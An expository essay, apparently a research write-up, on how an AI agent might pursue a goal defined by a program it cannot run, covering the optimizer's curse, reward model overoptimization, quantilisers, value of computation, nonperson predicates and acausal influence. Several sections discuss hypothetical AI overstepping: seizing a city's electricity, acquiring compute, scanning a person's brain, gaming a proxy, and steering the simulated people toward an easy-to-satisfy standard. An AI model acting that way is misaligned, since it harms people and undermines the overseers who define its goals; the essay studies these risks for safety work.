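Estimates of the expected score also bias choice, because the agent acts on the highest one, and an estimate is more likely to be the highest if it is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that an agent that takes its estimates at face value should expect the chosen option to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

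*Optimizer’s curse*, an EA Forum page, quotes their simplest example. Three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the agent expects 0.85 and gets 0. The gap grows with the number of options:

| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the best-looking one, in standard deviations |
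|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

If a thousand actions would each score 60 and the standard deviation of the errors is 10 points, the agent will expect about 92 from the action it picks.

The curse is weaker when one option really is better than the others. Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated the average disappointment for three options with different true values. When the gap between values is one standard deviation of the error, the disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At two standard deviations, these figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent. They correct the 2006 paper, which gave a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of one standard deviation because of a mistake in the simulation.

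When the options are equally good, the agent is disappointed but loses nothing by its choice. It does lose when its estimates are less precise for some actions than for others. Suppose a hundred well-understood actions would each score 70, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. A hundred poorly understood actions would each score 60, and the estimates of those have a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 75 in the first group and about 85 in the second, so the agent will usually pick a poorly understood action and lose 10 points. Selection by point estimate therefore favours the actions the agent knows least about, as selection by upper bound does.

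### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose that before looking at an action, the agent expects a score of m, with a standard deviation of s, and that its estimate x has an error with a standard deviation of e. If both distributions are normal and the error is independent of the true score, the agent should expect a score of

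m + (x − m) · s² / (s² + e²).

The fraction on the right is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a vague one. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards m.

Suppose two more actions, E and F, are of a kind that scores 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The agent estimates E at 85 with an error of 20 and F at 75 with an error of 5. For E, the fraction is 100/500 = 0.2, so the agent should expect 60 + 0.2 × 25 = 65. For F, it is 100/125 = 0.8, so the agent should expect 60 + 0.8 × 15 = 72. The correction therefore moves F ahead of E.

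If the agent has the right distributions, shrinkage removes the curse. The corrected estimate for an action is its average true score across all the situations in which the agent would see the same evidence. Choosing the action with the highest estimate doesn't change that average, because the choice depends only on that evidence. When all the errors are equally large and the agent has the same prior expectation for every action, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking and only lowers the score the agent expects from the action it chooses.

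The agent also needs values for m, s and e. The 2026 blog post *The optimizer's curse*, by the co-author of a similar 2007 paper, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior distribution from the whole set of options. The size of the errors is harder to learn, because the agent never sees a score to compare its estimates with. If it thinks its error on E is 5 when the error is really 20, it will shrink 85 only to 80, prefer E to F, and lose 7 points on average. It could measure its errors on shorter versions of the same loop, if they behave like the full one.

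### When huge errors are not rare enough

Shrinkage by a fixed fraction also relies on the errors being roughly normal, so that very large ones almost never happen. Suppose an agent is choosing among 10,000 actions, of which 100 would score 90 and the rest would score 60. Its estimator is exact except for a fault that affects one action in a thousand at random and adds between 1,000 and a million points to the estimate. About ten actions are affected, and the one with the largest addition looks best. Choosing it is effectively choosing at random, so its expected score is about 60.3. The agent could have been certain of scoring 90 by choosing any action with an estimate of exactly 90. Multiplying all the estimates by 0.2 or 0.8 doesn't help, because the faulty ones stay at the top.

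Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They write the agent's estimate as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error, and ask what V is on average when U exceeds some threshold t. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the errors have light enough tails and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit as t rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough, and V's own tail is sufficiently lighter, the average of V falls back to what a random choice would give, because a very large U is then most likely due to a very large error alone.

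El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* about Goodhart's law, which states, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They prove that the law depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the true goal. If the tail is long, optimising the measure can work against the goal.

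Sound bounds can help an agent reject extreme overestimates. If it has a proof that no action scores more than 100, it can dismiss an estimate of half a million. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the extreme form of the problem. But errors of up to 100 points remain possible, which is enough to reverse any choice among A, B, C and D. If the goal program has no clamp, the agent may have no such bound.

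### Measurements on learned reward models

The best measurements of what happens when a system optimises an estimate too hard come from language models. Developers often train a network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The reward model stands in for human judgement much as an agent's estimate stands in for the output of its goal program.

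Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human, so that they could easily look up the true score. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked the true score. One optimisation method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest.

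The true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The formula peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the best distance would wipe out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, though it moved further from the original model to get the same effect.

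The normal model behind the shrinkage formula doesn't allow this fall. If the proxy were the true score plus independent normal noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher true score on average, though the gain in the true score would be smaller than the gain in the proxy. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different form or that something besides noise is at work. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences.

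In 2022 it was unclear how the peak depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an answer. In their theoretical model, each answer has an independent, normally distributed true score with a standard deviation of σ. The system learns about the scores from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given question. If K is the KL divergence that the system may use, its average gain over an uninformed choice is at most

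σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more comparisons, not more optimisation, can raise this limit, and they raise it slowly. If the gain grows as the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons takes 1,000⁴, or a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a true reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest true score reached at any level of optimisation. The square root of ln M explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in this peak. Growth in proportion to M, or to its square root, fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, the data did not distinguish the square root of ln M from ln M itself.

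An agent that has never seen its goal program compare two actions is at M = 0, where the limit on its gain is also 0. In the model, comparisons are the only source of information, and because the scores are independent, a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. An agent with a goal program also has the program's text. Analysing B's loop, for example, establishes a minimum of 60 without any comparisons. But where the agent can't settle a question by analysis and relies on guesses it can't check, the formula is a reason to optimise those guesses only weakly.

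### What an estimate leaves out

An estimate can also be wrong because it ignores something that matters. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses a model in which the state of the world consists of several good features that compete for limited resources. A proxy counts only some of them. In this model, maximising the proxy drives every other feature to its lowest possible value, because reducing an uncounted feature always frees resources for a counted one.

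In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, where x is the amount of happiness and y the amount of beauty. Neither can be negative, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. The best point has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that counts only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If the world started at 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it started at 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25. Neth therefore gives a condition that guarantees harm, which is that the world now has more than the minimum of some uncounted feature and every achievable state with the minimum of that feature is worse than the present one.

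An agent with a goal program might be able to predict how the simulated person would judge health and income, but not how they would judge friendship. If it leaves friendship out of its estimates, it will favour plans that trade friendship away. The agent's own search produces these errors, so they aren't random.

How bad this can get depends partly on how capable the agent is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe with virtually any fixed goal that scores outcomes, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The paper compares a robot that runs an untrained network and falls over harmlessly with a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen function of its camera input, which could mean rearranging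 the world beyond recognition. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and also gives valuable results.

Christiano's specification is partly meant to supply that information, since a complete model of a brain contains far more about a person's values than any list of instructions. But the agent optimises its estimate of the output, which contains only the information the agent has extracted.

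Neth considers changing the proxy whenever it starts to fail. One version, "chill optimization", stops as soon as things get worse and starts again only after somebody has built a better proxy. This requires a way to tell whether things are getting worse, which a program that nobody runs can't provide. Living people who resemble the simulated person could give a partial warning by objecting.

### Choosing from the best tenth

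Another remedy is to search less hard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists two ways. A satisficer takes the first action that exceeds some threshold, and a quantiliser picks at random from the top few per cent. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilisers in a paper for a 2016 workshop.

A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution over actions, for example one that gives each action the probability that a sensible human would take it. Write T(a) for the probability of action a. The quantiliser ranks the actions by estimated score and keeps the best ones until their probabilities under T add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to T. The probabilities of the remaining actions have to add up to 1 instead of q, so each grows by a factor of 1/q. If Q(a) is the probability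 that the quantiliser picks a, then for every action

Q(a) ≤ T(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any harm that an action might do, measured as a number that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ T(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantiliser's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of drawing from the trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that an agent that picks from the top 10 per cent has at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and one that picks from the top 1 per cent has at most 100 times.

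The designers don't need to know what c is. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the plans a human would choose leads to a disaster that the agent's estimates don't reflect. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser's chance of choosing such a plan is at most 1 in 100, even if all the disastrous plans look excellent. A maximiser would be certain to choose a disastrous plan if it ranked highest. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected score by the agent's own estimates. Any such strategy must keep each action's probability at or below T(a)/q, because otherwise the guarantee would fail for a harm that only that action causes. Within this limit, a strategy gets the highest expected score by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as it can, as a quantiliser does.

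Quantilising also limits the optimiser's curse. If all the actions are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, those in the top tenth are overrated by about 1.75 standard deviations on average, and those in the top hundredth by about 2.7. These figures stay the same whether the agent considers a thousand actions or a billion.

Best-of-n sampling gives a similar guarantee. The sampler can pick an action a only if it appears among the n draws, which has probability at most n·T(a), so the expected harm is at most n times that of the trusted distribution. With 60,000 draws, the most that Gao and colleagues used, this bound is too loose to be of almost any use.

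Developers more often limit the KL divergence itself, but this is weaker protection against rare disasters. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are heavy-tailed, a system can reach an arbitrarily high estimated reward with a KL divergence close to zero and no gain in true value. Suppose a disastrous action has a probability of one in a billion. Raising it to one in a thousand requires a KL divergence of only about 0.013, because the system behaves normally the rest of the time. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 could raise it to at most one in 100 million. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, but the researchers warn that future models may not.

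### Limits of quantilisers

The guarantee limits harm to a multiple of what the trusted distribution would do, so it offers little protection if ordinary actions are already dangerous. MIRI's summary mentions this, along with trouble in repeated games. If an agent quantilises several decisions separately, the factors multiply. If harm occurs only when all of ten independent choices come from their top tenths, the agent causes it 10^10 times as often as someone who draws from the trusted distribution each time. The agent can avoid this by ranking whole sequences of choices and quantilising once, but long sequences are harder to evaluate.

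Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, found that the direction of the errors also matters. Quantilising gives the best guarantee if the estimate can overrate an action by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. If the estimate can underrate actions by any amount but can't overrate them by much, either maximising the estimate or imitating the trusted distribution gives a better guarantee. If both kinds of error are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

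A sound upper bound on the goal program's score fits the first case, because it never underrates an action. A quantiliser can therefore use this bound as its score, even though it is the worst bound for an optimist. To guarantee a score, however, the agent also needs a limit on how much the bound overrates actions, on average, over the trusted distribution.

Carey's experiments had mixed results. He gave agents misleading goals in three simulated environments. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forwards but rewarded it for leaning forwards, so a maximiser learned to lean and fall over. Quantilisers did better than maximisers in all three environments. With the hopping robot, quantilisers that copied the best 1 per cent of demonstrations also clearly beat plain imitation. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments, including a pinball game,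 the only environment in which the theory gave a guarantee. Carey's quantilisers learned from a finite set of demonstrations, so they only approximated the ones in the theorems.

Other researchers doubt that the method is practical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, even where the agent's estimates are fine, and so would reduce performance too much for the safety it brings. A table in *MONA* (2025) notes that the method needs a reliable distribution of returns and that "good enough" is hard to assess. In the discussion of a newsletter by the research organisation Forethought, one participant said that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

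An old objection to satisficers is that building a powerful maximiser is an effective way to reach almost any threshold. A quantiliser is less likely to build one if the trusted distribution gives that action a very low probability.

Nesov, who proposed the proof-based agent, regards any description of extrapolated volition that people can write today as a proxy. For AI systems that aim at extrapolated volition, he advises against optimising too hard in the near term, and he recommends keeping boundaries between people and between communities so that strong optimisation stays within them. He thinks optimisation should be no stronger than the proxy's accuracy justifies, which can change as the proxy improves, and that the system should remain open to correction.

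A quantiliser can still carry out a common type of plan whose effects spread everywhere. Limiting the agent's scope confines the damage, even if the plan is unusual. If somebody had swapped the branches in B's loop, an agent confined to one community would do its harm only there, leaving others free to notice. The boundary has to be defined, though, and an agent that optimises hard will find any gaps in the definition. A participant in the same discussion objected that any safeguard may fail, even one with no known flaw, so designers still have to ask whether the goal is worth aiming at.

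| Approximation | Direction of the bias | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed lower bound | Against actions that are hard to analyse, such as C | Bound the difference between two actions directly, or analyse promising actions more closely |
| Widened bound | Against actions whose real limits are not among the thresholds, such as D | Take thresholds from the program's text, or delay the widening |
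| Guaranteed upper bound | Towards actions that nobody has analysed | Use it only to rule actions out |
| Midpoint of the bounds | Against good actions with one very loose bound, such as D | Treat the interval as a limit on the estimate, and not as the estimate |
| Highest of many estimates | Towards actions with large errors | Shrink each estimate according to the size of its error |
| Shrunken estimate with heavy-tailed errors | Towards the most extreme errors | Cap estimates with sound bounds, and limit optimisation |
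| Estimate that omits something valuable | Towards actions that sacrifice what it omits | Stop early, revise the estimate, and limit the scope of optimisation |
| Choice from the top fraction q | Towards what the trusted distribution already does, including its mistakes | Improve the trusted distribution, and rank whole plans instead of single steps |

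## Whether the agent is driven to run the program after all

An agent could reduce most of the biases in its approximations by computing more, and the most thorough computation would be to run the goal program. In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's specification, *formalizing value extrapolation*, a commenter granted that an AI could in principle reason about the program's output without running it, but feared that in practice "the AI might eat the universe" if learning the output took that much computing power.

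Other researchers expect many kinds of agent to want more computing power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, summarise Steve Omohundro's argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have reasons to acquire computing power and other resources. Hibbard (2014), in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, argues that an agent with limited resources has to approximate the value of its options, and will act to increase its computing resources because better approximations lead to better choices. An agent that can't run its goal program always has to approximate, but how much of its resources it should put into this depends on how valuable the extra knowledge is.

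### The value of a computation

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus a penalty for computing. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) explains that the definition assumes the agent continues optimally after the first computation, so the penalty includes any later computations. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and acts. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) traces the idea to Ronald Howard's work on the value of information, which concerned facts about the outside world rather than information the agent gets by thinking.

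Given the probabilities of 0.8 for a score of 95 and 0.2 for a score of 20, choosing C now is worth 80. B is worth 75. Suppose that the agent could learn C's score before choosing. If the score is 95, it takes C, and if the score is 20, it takes B. Its expected score is then

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91.

The information is worth 11 points, or 8 after a fee of 3. If the stakes are a million times larger, the information is worth a fee of up to 11 million points.

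The agent could also give up points to learn B's score. Suppose that B scores 60 with probability 5/8 and 100 with probability 3/8, independently of C. If the agent learned only B's score, it would take B at 100 and C otherwise, for an expected score of 3/8 × 100 + 5/8 × 80 = 87.5. That information is worth 7.5 points, but much less to an agent that already knows C's score. If C scores 20, the agent takes B anyway, because B scores at least 60 and A scores 50. If C scores 95, there is a 3/8 chance that B would be 5 points better, so the information is worth 1.875 points. An agent that gives up 3 points for each score it learns should therefore learn C's score but not B's.

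*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) gives the general procedure. The agent keeps performing the computation with the highest net value until none has positive net value, then takes the action that looks best. A computation that can't change the choice is irrelevant, such as learning B's score when C scores 20. Russell tested such a program at the board game Othello against a standard program that searched six moves deep. His program won six games to two and examined 76,371 positions, while the standard program examined 4,640,323.

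Researchers still use this approach. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, applies it to decisions about when to reason, use tools or check results. The paper states that more computation is "not an objective in itself".

### When to stop

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that if each computation lowers an ideal agent's score by c, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. Learning the scores of both B and C would raise the agent's expected score from 80 to 92.5, so perfect information is worth 12.5 points. If each computation deducts 0.01 points, the agent performs at most 1,250 on average. Running all 10^30 passes of C's loop would be worthwhile only if each pass deducted less than about 10^−29 points.

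The limit applies to the average, and a particular agent may far exceed it. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, the first option succeeds half the time, and the second succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate trials of the second option. If each trial takes little enough computation, the agent should continue until successes and failures differ by 2. Each pair of trials has a 4/9 chance of producing one success and one failure, so about one agent in 3,300 is still undecided after 20 trials. No fixed number of trials is certain to be enough, so even an ideal agent sometimes uses more computation on a decision than the decision is worth.

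Partial information can be nearly as useful as the full answer, and getting it takes far less computation. C's possible scores of 95 and 20 came from approval rates of 6 days in 11 and 21 days in 43. If the days are independent, the agent can simulate 1,000 of them, check which rate the result is closer to, and be right about 96 per cent of the time. This raises its expected score by about 10 points, to about 90, while simulating all 10^30 days would raise it by about 11.

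*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* warns that choosing what to compute may itself require an extremely large amount of computation. One shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last. This is optimal when each computation helps less than the one before, but otherwise the agent can stop too early. Callaway and colleagues describe an emergency manager who uses simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, but two or more could be. Similarly, a long proof about C's score may be useless to the agent until the last line, so an agent using the shortcut would never begin it.

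Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent using the shortcut would run another computation, an ideal agent would too. Replacing the shortcut with a better rule can therefore make an agent compute more. Callaway and colleagues trained an agent to estimate the value of a computation from the value of one more step and the value of perfect information. In a task of deciding when to stop gathering evidence, it did 20.3 per cent better on average than an agent using the shortcut.

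### Where the cost comes from

These limits on computation depend on how much the agent loses by computing. If the time, energy and materials it uses don't affect the goal program's score, and the agent doesn't need them for anything else, then c is zero, Hay and colleagues' limit is infinite, and a gain of even a hundredth of a point would justify filling a continent with computers.

The designers can add an explicit penalty to the goal, but they have to choose its size. A penalty of 3 points stops the agent from learning B's score in the example, but it wouldn't if the stakes were a million times larger. Hay and colleagues mention another option, a fixed limit on computation that applies whatever the stakes are. If the limit covers only the agent's own computing, the agent could get around it by building a second machine or persuading people to do the work.

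The goal program may also penalize acquiring computers, since it would score the consequences of that action like any other. Suppose the agent could learn C's score by seizing a city's electricity supply, but believes there is a 0.9 probability that the modelled person would deduct 50 points for this. The expected penalty is 45 points and the information is worth 11 points, so the agent should not seize the supply.

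A participant in the 2012 discussion similarly argued that if the AI can work out that taking over the world would serve its goal, it can probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. This participant was more worried that an AI that starts with a realistic amount of computing power would fail to do anything at all.

Another participant thought the danger came from the AI's early ignorance. The less an AI knows about its goal, the more likely it is to gather resources at the expense of things it later discovers it values. With a goal as complicated as Christiano's, it might never get past this destructive phase. The same participant had proposed a variant in which the AI does run the program, simulating a team of researchers for a fixed number of steps and then handing over control to whatever they have produced. Until then, it would care about finishing the simulation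 and not about anyone outside it, so it might destroy the rest of the human world.

An AI that estimates its goal from the beginning is safer than this variant if it learns the easy facts first. Finding out that people object to losing their electricity takes much less work than finding C's exact score. But the AI needs a source for these easy facts. One critic imagined replacing the brain data in Christiano's definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data without revealing them. The definition would still pick out the same number, because its unlimited hypothetical computer could search for data that match the code. A real AI couldn't break the code, so it couldn't learn from the definition alone that the modelled person objects to torture. The reply was that the AI could ask people, or borrow the models that people have of one another. The critic doubted that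 this would work, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally enough to ask the question in the AI's own terms.

### Refining only what matters to the choice

The agent can also save computation by studying only the details of the program that could change its choice. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this for hardware designs in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003).

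1. Build a coarse model that over-approximates what the design can do, and try to prove the desired property of the model. If the proof succeeds, the property also holds for the real design.
2. If it fails, produce a counterexample, which is a run of the model that violates the property.
3. Check whether the real design could follow that run. If so, the property is false.
4. If not, the counterexample is spurious and the model is too coarse. Find the point where the run departs from every real one, split the model's state there into smaller states, and start again.

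Suppose the agent wants to know whether another action, J, is certain to beat A, which scores 50. J's score starts at 60, and its loop also has a switch, which is off at first. On each pass, the simulated person decides whether to flip the switch. Turning it on adds 5 points and turning it off subtracts 5. A coarse model that ignores the switch allows the score to fall on every pass, so it gives the counterexample 60, 55, 50. The real program can't take the first step because the switch is already off. The method therefore splits the starting state by the switch's position. In the new model, the score is 60 when the switch is off and 65 when it is on, so J beats A. The agent has proved this without examining how the person decides.

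There may be many ways to split a state. The coarsest split that removes the counterexample gives the smallest new model, but Clarke and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known. They instead use a faster procedure that finds a good enough split. They tested their tool on a Fujitsu chip design of about 10,000 lines that two other checkers couldn't handle. It simplified away 144 of about 350 variables, needed only three refinements, and found a subtle error.

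Refinement is much less useful for C. If the agent asks whether C is certain to score at least 60, the coarse model gives a counterexample in which the person disapproves too often. To check it, the method must work out what the person would really decide, day by day, until a decision differs from the counterexample. After the split, the next counterexample agrees with the real decisions up to that day and differs later. Unless the method finds a general fact about the person, it simulates them one day at a time and ends up running the program.

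### Scanning the questioner's brain

When the goal depends on a real person, the agent may get more information from that person than from computing. In the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), the goal is what somebody would have answered if a file on their computer had contained a different question. A critic of the proposal described how an AI might pursue this goal with a questioner called Cindy. The file is in the past, so the AI reconstructs the situation in as much relevant detail as it can, inserts the new question and simulates what happens next. Because the answer depends heavily on what was going on in Cindy's brain at the time, scanning her brain is the obvious way to make the simulation accurate and repeatable.

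A single scan might lead to a great deal of simulation. If the AI is unsure how accurate its model of Cindy is, it might run the scene many times with small variations and adopt the most common answer. The simulated Cindy might also decide that a day isn't long enough to define a good goal. She would then answer with her notes and a request to be asked again with the notes attached, so the AI would simulate another Cindy, and perhaps many more.

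The critic thought the AI might hold back somewhat, because it would already have some idea of what Cindy values and might try to limit its side effects. If it expects her answer to condemn scanning people by force, it has a reason not to scan her, as it had a reason not to seize the electricity. This reason is weak if Cindy agrees to the scan, but her consent wouldn't settle whether the AI may then create and delete thousands of copies of her.

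### Models that may be people

A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person may itself be a person. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Nonperson Predicates*, compares predicting people with predicting planets. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from disturbances in the orbit of Uranus, which required them to model a simplified Uranus from moment to moment. An AI predicting a person as accurately as possible may likewise model a simplified person from moment to moment. If asked whether it was conscious, this model would say yes for much the same reasons as the original person. An AI might try trillions of such models and delete each one when its predictions failed, which could amount to killing trillions of people.

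Christiano's program could add many more people. He expected that the modelled person would soon create a community to work with, perhaps from copies of themselves or simulations of worlds like Earth. If nobody runs the program, these people exist only in a definition, but an agent that ran it could bring all of them into existence, along with any suffering in the simulated worlds.

A model with many details left out may still be sentient as a whole, because the parts its designers have marked "abstract" are still part of the computation. Yudkowsky asks how anyone who replies that such a model wouldn't be conscious could know this.

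Yudkowsky proposes a test called a nonperson predicate, which returns 1 for any program that is a person and either 0 or 1 for any other program. A result of 0 ("Definitely not a person") therefore guarantees that the program isn't a person, while a result of 1 ("Don't know") leaves the question open (Yudkowsky, 2015, *Nonperson predicate*). Designers can combine several of these tests, as they can with sound tests for harm. A quick test could clear most programs, and slower, more specific ones could check models of people.

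The test must be able to return "don't know", because a program might simulate a person only if some other program halts, and no method can always determine that. A test that clears only rocks would never clear a person, but the test also has to clear enough useful programs for someone to build a capable AI from them, including some that predict people reasonably well. Yudkowsky expects this to be difficult, because an AI that gains from accurate models of people will tend to find any flaws in the test. If the test clears every program below a certain size, the AI could divide a simulated person among many small programs that exchange messages, and the test would clear each of them.

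A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an AI forbidden to simulate a hypothesis could still consider it by reasoning about the model's abstract properties. Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction between running a model and reasoning about it was important. The reasoning would have to pass the test too, because detailed enough reasoning about a person might amount to a simulation.

The test itself must not create a person either. Running a program and asking it whether it is conscious would create any person it contains before the test gave its answer. A more subtle analysis might simulate a person as one of its steps, even when the program it is analysing would not. The designers can't rule this out by applying the test to itself, because they would have to run it first. They need some other reason to trust it, such as its being simple enough to understand completely.

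When the economist Robin Hanson asked why the AI couldn't solve this problem for its designers, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. He admitted he had no nontrivial nonperson predicate.

Another commenter doubted that being a person is all or nothing, and cared somewhat about dogs and a little about flies. On this view, a program that is definitely not a person could still suffer, so the test should clear only programs that can't suffer. It would then return "don't know" more often.

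Some of the agent's methods for studying its goal program could pass such a test much more easily than others. The interval analysis of C tracks two numbers and skips the simulated person's decisions, so it is hard to see how it could contain a person. The estimate of the approval rate requires simulating 1,000 days of a life. If that simulation can't pass the test, the agent has to give up the 10 points the estimate was worth, unless it can learn the approval rate another way, such as by asking living people who resemble the simulated person.

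## Whether the agent can change what the program would say

The methods for studying a goal program treat its output as something the agent has to find out. In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's specification, a commenter worried that the agent might also have some control over the output, which depends on what a hypothetical person decides. That person might think about the agent, and the commenter asked whether the agent would use "acausal control" to make the person settle on a definition of value that is easy to maximise. Acausal control is the influence a choice has through somebody's prediction of it, without any physical effect. On further thought, the commenter called this "a pretty strong argument against the whole 'indirect normativity' idea", one that applies whatever kind of object the person returns.

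A fixed program's output can depend on the agent's decision if part of the program works out that decision, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem.

### The objection step by step

Suppose the people in the program intend to grade strictly, and the agent expects their strict standard to give 50 for A, 75 for B and 80 for C. Before they settle on this standard, they use their computers to work out what the agent will do. If they find that it will take A however they grade, they see no point in being strict and return 100. The agent then does best by taking A, even though A is the worst action by the strict standard.

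The argument has five premises.

1. The agent takes whichever action goes with the highest output, even if the only link between them is that the program works out what the agent will do.
2. The people in the program work out what the agent will do.
3. They do this before they settle on a standard, and what they find affects which standard they choose.
4. For at least one choice the agent could make, they would settle on a standard that is easy to satisfy.
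5. The agent can work out which choice that is.

It follows that the agent makes that choice, and gets a high score for something the people would otherwise have graded badly.

The fifth premise requires only that the agent make a good guess about whether the people will relax their standard. If the agent assigns probability p to their relaxing it, A has an expected value of 100p + 50(1 − p), which is more than C's 80 whenever p is above 0.6.

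A designer could try to deny the first premise by building an agent that counts only its physical effects, but that agent would have no reason to do anything if the goal program takes no input. Nobody ever runs the program, so no action has a physical effect on its output. The goal can guide an agent only if the agent counts the kind of influence that the objection is about.

### Keeping the agent out

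One participant answered that the AI can't control a program that takes no input from it, so the program should take no input at all and return its result blindly. This denies the second premise. The participant compared the setup to the reverse of the AI box problem, where people try to confine an AI so that it can't influence anyone outside. Here the people are inside and have to keep the AI out. They already have a good reason not to run any dangerous AI in their world, so the participant saw no additional problem.

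A program that takes no input can still have an output that depends on what the agent does, as the world() program in Newcomb's problem shows. If the program simulates people with unlimited computers, they could reconstruct the agent from what they know about its designers, or reason about it without running it. But if they ignored the agent completely, its actions would make no difference to the output.

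This is less of a problem when the program returns a score for each action, as Leake and Persson's does. The people can score A, B and C without asking which one the agent will take. They could still think about the agent, but the goal no longer requires them to.

### Two kinds of influence

For programs that return a single number, the same participant drew a distinction. The AI is supposed to control the utility value. It is not supposed to control the researchers who prepare the definition of that value. In code, the distinction looks like this:

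```
def goal():
    standard = reflect()
    return standard(agent())
```

The agent's choice should affect the last line but not the line before it, which contradicts the third premise. If the standard is strict whatever the agent does, its options are worth 50, 75 and 80, so it chooses C.

Another participant asked how giving the AI a utility function to maximise differs from having people run that function themselves and return the resulting number. In the second case, the function has to include a description of the AI, so the AI is inside the program after all. The first participant replied that the people could define the value abstractly instead of running anything to get it.

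The distinction holds only as long as the people respect it, because the form of the program can't enforce it. If they may run anything they like, reflect() can contain a copy of the agent, and the standard can then depend on what the copy does. Searching the program's text for the agent's code wouldn't rule out this dependence, because people can predict an agent without copying it. They could prevent it by fixing the standard before they model the agent to calculate the score. But if they can change the standard when they dislike the result, the agent's choice affects the standard again.

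The simulated people may also have good reasons to break the rule. Christiano thought that once they are powerful enough, they "let the AGI in" to control it. Another participant took him to mean that the distinction is a safety heuristic, which the simulated researchers could drop once they knew enough theory to model the AI safely. A defender of the single-number version added that the people could watch the AI reasoning about them when they decide how to reward it, and could, for example, encourage it to replace itself with a different sort of agent.

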